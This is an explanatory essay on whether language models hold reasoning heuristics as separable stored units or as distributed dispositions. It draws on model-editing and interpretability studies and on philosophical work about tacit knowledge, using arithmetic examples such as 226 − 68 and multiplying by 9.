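# How language models hold learned reasoning heuristics: as separate stored units or as dispositions spread through the network

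## Facts, heuristics and general skill in a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. During training it learns vocabulary, facts and ways of approaching problems. Some of these approaches are rules of thumb, such as "check a small case first" or, when adding two numbers of roughly known size, "the result must lie between 150 and 180". Such rules are called reasoning heuristics. Each helps on a limited class of problems and fails in predictable ways outside it.

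Training produces these heuristics by adjusting a very large set of numbers in the model, without a programmer writing them in. Researchers disagree about what form a learned heuristic takes. It could be a stored unit, a part of the model that someone can remove, trigger, reuse or transplant separately from the rest. Or it could be a distributed disposition, a regular tendency to behave as the heuristic prescribes, which many parts produce together while also serving other functions. The difference matters to anyone who wants to remove a bad heuristic, because only a stored unit can be removed without affecting the rest of the model.

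General skill complicates the dispute because it raises performance across many kinds of problem without depending on any single rule. When a model gets better at sums, the higher score alone does not show whether the model learned a heuristic or became more capable overall.

### From prompt to next token

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network made of a stack of similar layers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates one with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should continue with "Paris". The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds two things to the vector at every position. Attention adds information drawn from earlier tokens, so that the position of "in" can receive something about the Eiffel Tower.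 The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, works on each position separately and adds a contribution of its own. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward layer. Because the layers only ever add, the vector acts as a running total, and researchers call it the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce a longer text it appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again.

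A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they are the same for every prompt. Its activations, including those in the residual stream, are the values it computes from the weights for a particular prompt. A heuristic that persists across problems must be in the weights somehow, but most methods for finding it work on activations.

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, by the count of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Their paper also made popular a way of taking such a layer apart. Leaving out a constant term, the output for an input vector $x$ is a sum over neurons:

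$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, a vector that determines which inputs switch the neuron on, and a value $v_i$, a fixed vector that it writes to the residual stream when it is on. The function $f$ turns negative matches into zero, so a neuron whose pattern is absent contributes nothing. Many newer models compute the match with an extra gating step, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, as *MuEdit* (2026), a paper on editing models, points out.

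Geva and colleagues then examined what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded to fragments ending in the word "press", and another to fragments that break off inside a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Neurons in lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while those in upper layers more often responded to a shared topic.

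In the paper that founded the key-value view, the measured arrangement was less tidy than the word "memory" suggests. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. Most predictions therefore came from a mixture of neurons, although each neuron had patterns that a person could name.

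### Facts, the easier case

The key-value view soon led to attempts to find individual facts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) proposed a way to identify the few neurons that express a given fact. It reported that suppressing these neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, while amplifying them strengthened it.

Meng and colleagues went further and rewrote facts in the weights. They treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To find where a model recalls the object, they run it three times. The first run is normal, and they save every activation. In the second, they add noise to the subject's tokens, and the right answer loses most of its probability. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved activation. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried the missing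 information. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring the contribution of feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), acts on one of those layers. It treats the layer's second weight matrix $W$ as a table that maps keys to values. The editor computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging the activations that its name produces in different contexts, then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. A small correction to the matrix connects the two:

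$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the value the layer now returns for $k_*$ and the value the editor wants, and $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the correction disturbs other entries as little as possible. The best-known edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On their project page, Meng and colleagues show the edited model placing the tower in Rome when the prompt concerns travel from Berlin or places near the tower. In a test of 2,000 edits on GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 99.1 per cent of reworded prompts. Similar subjects, which the edit should not have changed, kept their correct answer in 78.9 per cent of cases, against 83.0 per cent before editing. ROME writes a fact as a pattern across the whole matrix rather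 than assigning it to particular neurons.

Later work has weakened parts of that picture. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call the thesis that feed-forward neurons store knowledge "at best, an oversimplification". They found that edits often fail to carry over to reversed statements and synonyms, and that the search used to find facts also "locates" grammatical number in two neurons. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that the layer where tracing places a fact does not predict the layer where an edit works. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used nine methods to teach Llama-3-8B new answers and then negated the prompt ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not"). On one standard dataset, the edited model still gave the new answer in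 67 to 77 per cent of cases. They report this failure on all four of their datasets, though on one of them their figures are below 10 per cent when only the test prompt is negative.

The weaker claim, that facts sit mainly in feed-forward layers, still has support. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this claim but argues that a layer with individual neurons for individual facts would hold far fewer facts than real models do.

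### Why a heuristic is harder to find

Tracing and editing both rely on a fact having a subject, whose tokens the experimenter can corrupt, and an object, whose probability the experimenter can measure. The rule that a sum such as 68 + 95 lies between 150 and 180 has no subject, since it applies to hundreds of pairs of numbers. It also has no single answer token, since it can at most make 31 candidates somewhat more likely. The heuristic "check a small case first" suits these methods even less, because it starts a stretch of reasoning that the model could word in many ways and so predicts no particular token.

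A heuristic shows up only across many problems, as a pattern in what the model gets right and wrong, whereas a single prompt can reveal a fact. Different heuristics can also produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has one rule that puts 68 + 95 between 150 and 180 and another that says the result ends in 3. That leaves 153, 163 and 173, and a third rule about remainders on division by 3 picks out 163. A model with a narrower range rule, from 160 to 170, needs only the last digit to reach 163. Budding gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs, whose answers might fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well.

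Researchers still disagree, for example, about how language models add. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) favour an explanation based on sets of neurons that each respond to an arithmetic pattern. They also list rival explanations from other groups: symbolic pattern matching, separate pathways for rough size and exact digits, and geometric representations of numbers. All of these explanations have to account for many of the same correct sums.

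The results on facts therefore may not hold for heuristics. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* left open whether a transformer can use its stored facts in reasoning.

### Four ways to get 163

The simplest way for a model to answer 68 + 95 is to recall the answer. The line "68 + 95 = 163" may have appeared in its training text, and the model reproduces it as it would the name of a capital city. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store very common patterns more or less whole. A model that relied on memory alone would do no better than chance on a neighbouring sum that was not in its training text.

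A model that uses heuristics reaches 163 because several partial rules overlap there, as in the example above. It can also solve new sums within the range the rules cover. When a rule is missing or wrong, the model's wrong answers typically have the right last digit but are off by ten, or are about the right size but have the wrong last digit.

A full algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer to every sum of its type. For 68 + 95, the school method adds 8 and 5, writes 3, carries 1, and then adds 6, 9 and the carried 1. A model that followed these steps would solve 368 + 595 the same way. It could still make mistakes. If it dropped the carry in 68 + 95, it would get 153, which a faulty set of heuristics might also give. A single answer, right or wrong, therefore doesn't show which method the model used.

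General skill includes abilities such as keeping track of quantities through a long text and remembering what the question asks. These abilities help with an addition problem told as a story, and also with a seating puzzle that contains no arithmetic. They do not produce the answer to a sum by themselves, but they make the model more likely to apply whatever facts or heuristics it has for adding at the right moment and to the right numbers. A model's score on addition problems can therefore rise even if it has learned nothing new about addition.

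Real models may well combine all four. An observer also can't always get a model to show its working. Naganna and colleagues chose Llama 3 models because these represent every whole number from 0 to 999 as one token, so the model produces "163" in a single step, with no written carrying to inspect. The evidence then has to come from the answers to many sums taken together, or from inside the network.

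### Looking inside and interfering

Probing means training a small classifier to predict something from a model's activations. Naganna and colleagues used probes to read the answers to sums from the residual stream at the final token in Llama-3-8B, and based on the results they searched for neurons only in layer 16 and above. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

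Ablation switches off part of a model, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts, to see what the model can no longer do. Researchers also do the reverse and ablate everything outside a chosen set of parts. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains, counting from the score with everything ablated. If the score is 1.0 with the whole model, 0.8 with only the chosen set working and 0.2 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.6 out of 0.8, or 75 per cent.

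Activation patching, used above to trace facts, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For sums, an experimenter might run the model on 68 + 95 but replace one neuron's value with its value from a run on 21 + 34. If 163 becomes less likely and 55 more likely, that neuron helps cause the answer.

Steering adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers often compute this vector by taking the average activations on texts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on texts that do not. If adding the vector produces the behaviour, then the direction is sufficient to cause it, but the model may or may not use that direction without steering.

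Superposition complicates all of these methods. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap and each neuron helps represent several unrelated features. Garcia and colleagues analyse a related effect in which recalling one stored fact partly activates others. This "cross-talk" grows as the layer stores more facts and shrinks as the layer gets wider. If heuristics share neurons in the same way, ablating the neurons that implement a range rule will also damage other abilities, even if the rule has its own direction that a more precise intervention could remove.

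## What it means to have a rule: stored, executed or merely obeyed

Philosophers disputed what it takes for a machine to have a rule long before language models existed. In one example, the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett recalled a chess program's designer criticising a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped to predict the rival's play, because an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early", and the early queen moves resulted from computations about other things.

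Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks in what sense such a program could contain the rule at all. He first sets aside the case where the running program represents the goal explicitly even though no programmer wrote it down. For example, a program might have a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece whenever some condition holds. If that condition usually holds in the opening, the program will keep constructing the goal "deploy the queen" as it runs. Cummins supposes instead that the program never represents the goal explicitly, and looks for other places where the information could be.

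A program can hold information in the order of its steps. Cummins's simplest example is a program that diagnoses faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, the power supply must be fine, even if no entry in memory records this. Cummins calls such information control-implicit. A chess program could bring its queen out early in a similar way. Suppose it considers its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest, and goes on to the next piece only when it finds no acceptable move. Suppose also that its designers tuned the scoring of moves for the middle and end of the game, where aggression deserves a high score. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the moves it finds for its lesser pieces and reaches the queen much too soon.

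Information can also depend on a program's surroundings, and Cummins calls this kind domain-implicit. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" may lead to a house without stating where it is, and they fail if the car has moved. Good opponents might similarly exploit a chess program's poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board until only its queen can protect its knights. Drawing the queen out is then the opponents' goal, although the flaw is in the program's tactics.

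A test of a language model can produce the same illusion. If every word problem in the test puts the relevant numbers last, a model that just uses the last two numbers will seem to follow the heuristic "ignore irrelevant quantities". When the order of the numbers changes, the model will no longer seem to follow it.

### Executing a rule without representing it

Cummins also considers a program that does contain the line "if it is early in the game, then deploy the queen". He denies that even this program believes it should bring its queen out, because it executes the line without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. For Cummins, knowledge and belief require a representation that can serve as a premise in reasoning and that evidence can count for or against. The program's record of where the pieces stand can meet this standard, but the line about the queen cannot,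 because the program has no access to the line and so can't draw conclusions from it or give it up after a lost game.

Cummins draws the same distinction for a program that diagnoses faulty appliances. The program might hold in memory the belief that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infer from this that it should check the plug. It might instead hold the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in", which makes it faster and liable to different mistakes. Or the rule might be an instruction in the program itself, followed without being held in memory. Cummins would say that the program knows something in the first two cases, but he calls the third only "inexplicit information".

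In a language model, the closest thing to a represented rule is text. When a model writes "let me check a small case first", the sentence becomes part of its input, and later steps can build on it. The model executes the heuristics in its weights, so by Cummins's standard they don't count as knowledge. But an executed rule can still be stored separately. The line about the queen is a single instruction, and a programmer can delete it without changing the rest of the program. The program with badly tuned scoring has no such line, so the programmer would have to change how it scores moves, which would also affect its middle game. The dispute about heuristics in language models is mostly about which of these two chess programs the models resemble.

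### Can a network hold its beliefs one at a time?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks have no separate parts for separate beliefs. In everyday thinking, they point out, a person can gain or lose one belief and keep the rest. Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People also assume that a belief can affect someone's reasoning on one occasion but not on another. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler says that he slept at the hotel and came back on that train. If Clouseau infers that the butler is lying, he may have used either belief or both, and normally there is a fact about which. Ramsey and colleagues call states that behave in this way functionally discrete.

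To show what a network without such states looks like, they trained one, Network A, to judge whether 16 statements were true, including "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They encoded each statement as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They stopped training when the output was consistently above 0.9 for the true statements and below 0.1 for the false ones. They then trained Network B in the same way on the same statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs".

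In a database, the extra statement about fish eggs would be an extra entry. Networks A and B differed in many weights, and none of the differences corresponded to that statement. The network uses many weights in every judgement, and each weight affects how it judges many statements. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in a particular answer. They add that networks trained on slightly different lists of statements would all store the information that dogs have fur, but would share no feature that a theory of networks could identify as that belief.

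They argue that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist. The same conditional argument applies to heuristics. If a language model held its heuristics the way Network A holds its statements, no part of the model would be the heuristic "check a small case first".

A critic of Ramsey and colleagues could still look for discrete states in the network's activity. Each statement produces its own pattern in the four hidden units, such as (21, 75, 73, 12) for "Dogs have fur", and the critic could identify the belief with that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people keep their beliefs while not using them, whereas the pattern exists only while the network processes the statement. The same difficulty arises for any heuristic that researchers identify with an activation in a language model. The critic could instead identify the belief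 with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last, but argue that a distributed network gives no way to separate them, so nobody could say that the disposition for one belief was at work while the disposition for another was idle.

Ramsey and colleagues have a weaker answer to the suggestion that Network A has a discrete code nobody has noticed. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, where a casual observer would never find them, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they say it is up to their critics to find one. They describe no attempt to delete a statement from Network A by adjusting its weights. The network also had only four hidden units for 16 statements, so the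 statements had to share units.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to a different step. Ramsey and colleagues infer that because no distinct part of the network represents a given statement, the representation of that statement has no causal role. Egan replies that this follows only if a state must have a distinct physical part to cause anything, and that they give no argument for this requirement. She draws a comparison with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which molecular geneticists treat as one thing with one characteristic effect, although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. She also reports a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one representation can be added or deleted on its own, even though it is spread over the network.

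Egan was defending everyday talk about beliefs, and she did not claim that networks really contain them. Applied to heuristics, her argument separates the question of whether a heuristic occupies a small, compact part of the model from the question of whether it can be gained or lost independently of the rest. A pattern across thousands of weights could still count as a stored unit if an experimenter could subtract it and leave everything else intact. Finding that a heuristic involves many neurons is therefore not enough to show that it is a distributed disposition.

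### Evans's hundred sentences

A system can also obey a rule that has no counterpart inside it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations describe her movements correctly, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a similar view as standard among supporters of neural networks. On this view, which goes back to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, explicit rules describe an idealised part of what a network does, but the network doesn't know them, even tacitly. Smolensky compared the rules to Newton's laws, which describe the motion of large objects well although the deeper theory is quantum mechanics. The 1990 paper contrasts this view with a "rogue" model, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, embodies the rules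 and another does not.

Gareth Evans, a philosopher of language, looked for something between a written rule and mere obedience. He imagined a language with ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are a hundred sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

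Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form a hundred sentences. Two speakers understand all of them, but one learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while the other learned the 20 words and how to combine them. A linguist could describe either speaker with a theory of a hundred separate statements, or with a theory that has a rule for each word and a rule for combining them. Both theories give the same hundred meanings, so no test of those meanings can show which theory fits which speaker.

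The two kinds of learner differ in how their knowledge changes. Suppose a learner has met several sentences about John and several about baldness, but never "Fa" ("John is bald"). If she has learned the words, she understands "Fa" at once, while a learner of lists has to be told what it means. If an injury destroys the first learner's grasp of "a", she loses all ten sentences about John, whereas the list learner could lose "Fa" and keep "Ga". If both discover that "a" in "Fa" refers to John's brother, the one who knows the words will reinterpret the other nine sentences too, but the list learner has no reason to.

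For Evans, a speaker tacitly knows the rule for "a" if one state of the speaker is the common cause of how she understands all ten sentences. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, distinguishes this proposal from the idea that speakers implicitly believe the rules. On Evans's account, the rules describe dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. These differ from the "distributed disposition" in the debate about language models because a single state underlies each one.

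Martin Davies, another philosopher, turned the proposal into a condition on machines. A system is causally systematic with respect to a pattern in its transitions from input to output if one component or processor inside it mediates all the transitions that show the pattern. This condition answers an objection that W. V. Quine had raised against the linguist Noam Chomsky. Many different sets of rules can describe a speaker's behaviour equally well, and Quine asked what could make one of them the set that guides her. Davies's answer is that it depends on what causes the behaviour.

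Whether a heuristic has one cause or many does not depend on whether this state counts as "knowledge". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies himself lists three ways it differs from ordinary knowledge: a speaker has no conscious access to what she tacitly knows, she may lack the concepts needed to state it, and she cannot combine it with her other knowledge to draw new conclusions. For Cummins, the third difference alone would be enough to deny that the state is knowledge.

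### Nine times seven

The same contrast applies to the heuristic "to multiply by 9, multiply by 10 and subtract", which turns 9 × 7 into 70 − 7. Suppose two language models give the right answer for 9 times every whole number from 2 to 99, but one uses the heuristic and the other has memorized all 98 products.

During training, the model with the heuristic should start to get many products right at about the same time, including some that never appeared in its training text, whereas the other model has to be trained on each product. Damage that disables the heuristic should make the first model lose its products of 9 together, while damage to the second can remove 9 × 7 and leave 9 × 8. As a counterpart to the discovery about John's brother, an experimenter could retrain both models on a few false products, such as 9 × 7 = 77 and 9 × 8 = 88, which result from adding where the model should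 subtract. If the first model learns this as a change of rule, it will also give 66 for 9 × 6, while the second should still answer 54.

Networks may not give such clear results. The first model might learn the false products as two exceptions, as a person who suspected misprints would, and then it would answer 54 to 9 × 6 as well. It might also have a second way to find some products. Many people who know the trick also remember that 9 × 7 is 63, and a model that did both would lose very little accuracy when the heuristic failed.

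Quine's objection applies here too, because several rules can produce the same products. To multiply a number from 2 to 10 by 9, one can also take the number minus one as the first digit and choose the second digit so that the two add up to 9. This gives 63 for 9 × 7, just as 70 − 7 does. A model's answers would have a common cause under either rule, and it might learn or lose the products in the same order under both. Researchers can distinguish the rules by switching off the model's ability to multiply by 10, which should disrupt the calculation 70 − 7 but not the digit rule.

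The example also shows that little of a heuristic may be specific to it. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting are useful for many other problems. The heuristic adds only whatever makes the model use these two abilities, in this order, when it multiplies by 9. If an experimenter disables subtraction, the model will get products of 9 wrong, but it will also get 52 − 7 wrong, so the experiment will not have isolated the heuristic. The model holds the heuristic as a stored unit only if an experimenter could remove the connection between the two abilities and leave both intact.

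### From Davies's denial to Budding's defence

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations could not have tacit knowledge because they lack the structure it requires. As Budding explains the argument, one component can handle every input about coffee only if those inputs share a property that activates it. In a symbolic program, they share the symbol "coffee", which is the same in every sentence. In a distributed network, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce somewhat different patterns of activity, with no part exactly the same in both, so different components may handle them.

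His standard oddly puts a network with no common cause behind its answers in the same class as a table that lists every answer separately. But Network A, after training on its 16 statements, correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was among them. A table of those statements could not have judged either one. Networks can evidently generalise from one case to another through overlapping weights, without one component that handles all the cases. A distributed disposition would produce this kind of behaviour, so success on new problems cannot by itself establish tacit knowledge.

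Budding weakens Davies's requirement that inputs with similar meanings share an identical property. She argues that it is enough for the model to map them to nearby regions of its vector space. A language model's embedding layer does this when it turns tokens into vectors, and she thinks the closeness of the vectors guides similar inputs towards similar processing. Her evidence for a common cause comes from Meng and colleagues' edits of single facts in GPT-J. In a perfectly systematic network, an edit would carry over to every rewording of the fact and change no other fact. The real edits came close enough to this for her to conclude that at least some language models can have tacit knowledge, though she calls the evidence preliminary.

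Budding may concede more to Davies about inputs than she has to. In a transformer, the token "coffee" enters the first layer as the same vector in both phrases, apart from any signal about its position. The two vectors diverge only later, when attention mixes in information from the neighbouring words. The identical property that Davies wanted is therefore present at the input, at least where a shared word marks the pattern, as the 9 does in 9 × 7 and 9 × 14. This doesn't hold for "check a small case first". A problem about handshakes at a party and a problem about tiling a floor may both call for that heuristic, although they share hardly a word and their tokens need not be close in the embedding layer. A model that treats the two problems alike must bring their representations together in later layers, and the embedding layer doesn't guarantee that it will.

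Similar processing of very similar inputs is also weak evidence for a common cause, because almost any trained network shows it. As inputs gradually change, the set of neurons that respond can gradually change too, until two distant cases of the same pattern share few neurons. Each case is then processed much like its neighbours, but no component handles all of them. Budding's weaker requirement allows this but Davies's condition of causal systematicity does not, so the case for tacit knowledge has to rest on the evidence from edits.

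An edit that carries over to rewordings shows that one change can alter many answers, but not that one component produced the old ones. The edit may have added something new that overrides several older causes. Budding acknowledges Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work in layers other than the one where tracing places the fact. She suggests that a common cause may span several layers and that superposition may blur its boundaries. In tests by Liu and colleagues, edited models kept giving the new answer to negated prompts. This is a further difficulty, because a component that carried the fact should be involved only where the fact bears on the answer.

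Even if the edits succeeded completely, they would concern facts rather than heuristics. Budding uses "semantic rules" to mean representations of facts or other propositions that play a causal role. Her argument does establish that distributed representation alone is no reason to deny tacit knowledge to a language model, but experiments on a particular heuristic are still needed to determine whether it has a common cause.

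### Four criteria for a stored unit

Such experiments need more exact criteria for a stored unit. Henry's lost memory suggests that a unit should be separable, so that removing it spares the rest. Davies's common cause suggests that it should be reusable, with the same part at work in different contexts. Clouseau's two beliefs, either of which can be active while the other is idle, suggest that it should be addressable, meaning that one intervention can activate it. A fourth criterion, portability, is closer to software than to belief. A programmer can copy an instruction from one program to another, and a portable heuristic could likewise be put into a model that lacks it. The two positions predict different results for the rule about multiplying by 9.

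| Criterion | Experiment | If the heuristic is a stored unit | If it is a distributed disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | Remove the parts that matter most for products of 9 | Products of 9 fail together, while subtraction and products of 10 survive | Other abilities suffer as well, or the products of 9 hardly change |
| Reusable | Find the parts with bare sums such as 9 × 14, then test prices and word problems | The same parts do the work each time | The parts that do the work vary with the kind of problem |
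| Addressable | Make one change inside a model that is computing 9 × 14 in another way | The model switches to 140 − 14 and otherwise behaves as before | No single change produces the switch without altering much else |
| Portable | Copy the parts into a model that can multiply by 10 and subtract but doesn't use the rule | The second model starts to use the rule | Nothing happens, or the rule arrives only with a large share of the first network |

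The chess programs show why no single criterion is enough. In the program with the badly tuned scoring, a programmer could make early queen moves more frequent by giving aggression even more weight. One setting would control the behaviour, although the program has no rule about queens. But changing that setting also alters the middle game, and copying the scoring into a program that considers its pieces in a different order might not bring the queen out at all. The program with the explicit line passes more of the tests. A programmer can delete the line without affecting the middle game, use it for both White and Black, and copy it into another program that tracks the stage of the game and its queen's position.

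Reuse on its own is weak evidence for a different reason. The parts of a language model that process the numbers in a question are active in every multiplication and in many other tasks, so they would pass the test of reuse without carrying any heuristic. Reuse is informative only if removing the reused parts makes the model worse at multiplying by 9 and at little else.

An experiment can also fail to detect a heuristic that is stored separately. If the model can compute the same products another way, removing the unit will seem to have no effect. Superposition can make a separable heuristic look inseparable. A transplant between two separately trained models can fail only because they represent numbers differently, so a fair test of portability needs models that started from the same weights, or a way to translate between their representations.

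Most results will fall somewhere between the two columns. Removing a set of neurons might make a model fail on 80 per cent of the products of 9 it previously got right, and on 5 per cent of its other arithmetic. No philosophical argument settles how much other arithmetic a model may lose when a stored unit is removed, but an experimenter can remove an equally large random set of neurons and compare the damage. If removing the random set harms other arithmetic as much but leaves the products of 9 almost untouched, the chosen neurons have a special connection with those products, even though removing them also affects other arithmetic.

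## The case for stored units: neurons that each carry an arithmetic rule

The most detailed evidence for stored heuristics comes from arithmetic, where every problem has one right answer and researchers can test a rule on thousands of problems. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied the open models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that these models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and make the corresponding answers more likely. Their main results are for Llama3-8B, and their running example is the prompt "226 - 68 =", whose answer is 158.

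### Which parts compute 226 − 68

The prompt has four tokens: two numbers, the operator and the equals sign. Nikankin and colleagues patched one component at a time, an attention head or a feed-forward layer, with its value from a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If that component matters, the right answer $r$ (158) should become less likely and the other prompt's answer $r'$ (38) more likely. They measured the effect as

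$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $P$ is a probability before the replacement and $P^*$ the probability after it. The effect is zero if the replacement changes neither probability. Both fractions are ratios, so a component can score highly just by raising 38 from one chance in ten thousand to one in a thousand.

In Llama3-8B, the first feed-forward layer adds numerical details to each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, for example, and another to numbers ending in 8. Three attention heads, which matter for all four operations, then copy information to the final position. One copies the first number, one copies the operator and one copies the second number. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there.

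Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. To check that they had missed little, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values and computed its faithfulness. They started from the logit of the right answer, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Dividing this by the highest logit of any token gives a normalised logit, $NL$. The faithfulness of a circuit $c$ is then

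$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component averaged. $NL(M)$ is always 1, because they used only problems that the model solves. The circuit reached 0.96 on average over the four operations, and multiplication was lowest at 0.90. A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit solves 96 per cent of the problems. If the logit of 158 falls just below that of 168, the model answers 168, although the ratio is still close to 1.

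The same patching method works for single neurons. About 200 neurons in each of the later feed-forward layers, or 1.5 per cent of a layer, were enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons for each operation.

### How small increases add up to 158

One of these neurons, in layer 24, is strongly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. The vector it writes to the residual stream raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one operand, for instance when it is even. These neurons often write information for later layers to use and do not raise the logits of particular answers.

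Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to match neurons with rules. They recorded each neuron's activation on every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. If the rule concerned the result, they multiplied each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer, to obtain the neuron's contribution to that answer. They then compared the problems that the rule covers with an equal number of problems on which the neuron scores highest. If more than 60 per cent coincided, they counted the neuron as implementing the rule. For example, the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180" covers 4,216 subtractions in this range, so a neuron would need at least 2,530 of them among its top 4,216 problems.

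The candidate rules covered ranges, remainders, digit patterns, pairs of identical numbers and, for division, small sets of unrelated results. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91 per cent fitted at least one rule, and a neuron could fit several. For example, one neuron in layer 31 mostly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259 in addition, so it fits the ranges 240 to 270 and 250 to 300 and the pattern "the tens digit is 5". The 91 per cent is less striking than it sounds, because a neuron had to match only one rule in a long list, and the researchers had drawn up the types of rule after looking at the neurons. They also chose the 60 per cent threshold by estimating false matches by hand.

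The neurons determine the answer only in combination. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to every number ending in 8, and another adds 1 to every number with 5 as its tens digit. Then 158 gains 3, while 168, 155 and 258 gain only 2. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so this lead of 1 makes 158 about 2.7 times as likely as each of the others. With five such neurons of each kind, the lead would be 5 and 158 would be about 148 times as likely.

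### Removing one rule at a time

If a neuron carries a rule, switching the neuron off should mainly affect the problems the rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues took each rule in turn, set all its neurons to zero, and tested the model on 100 problems the rule covers and 100 it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on the others fell by less.

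The model therefore still solved about two thirds of the problems a rule covers with all of that rule's neurons switched off. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to every problem they should, and each problem falls under several rules, so the neurons for the other rules may be enough. When the researchers switched off neurons from several of the rules that apply to a problem, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. This comparison is demanding because the control neurons also matter for arithmetic.

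The accuracy figures don't show whether the model makes the mistakes the theory predicts. For example, if the model has lost the range rule, its wrong answers to 226 − 68 should still end in 8. An experimenter could count these errors to find out whether the neurons carry particular rules or just contribute more to arithmetic on some problems than on others.

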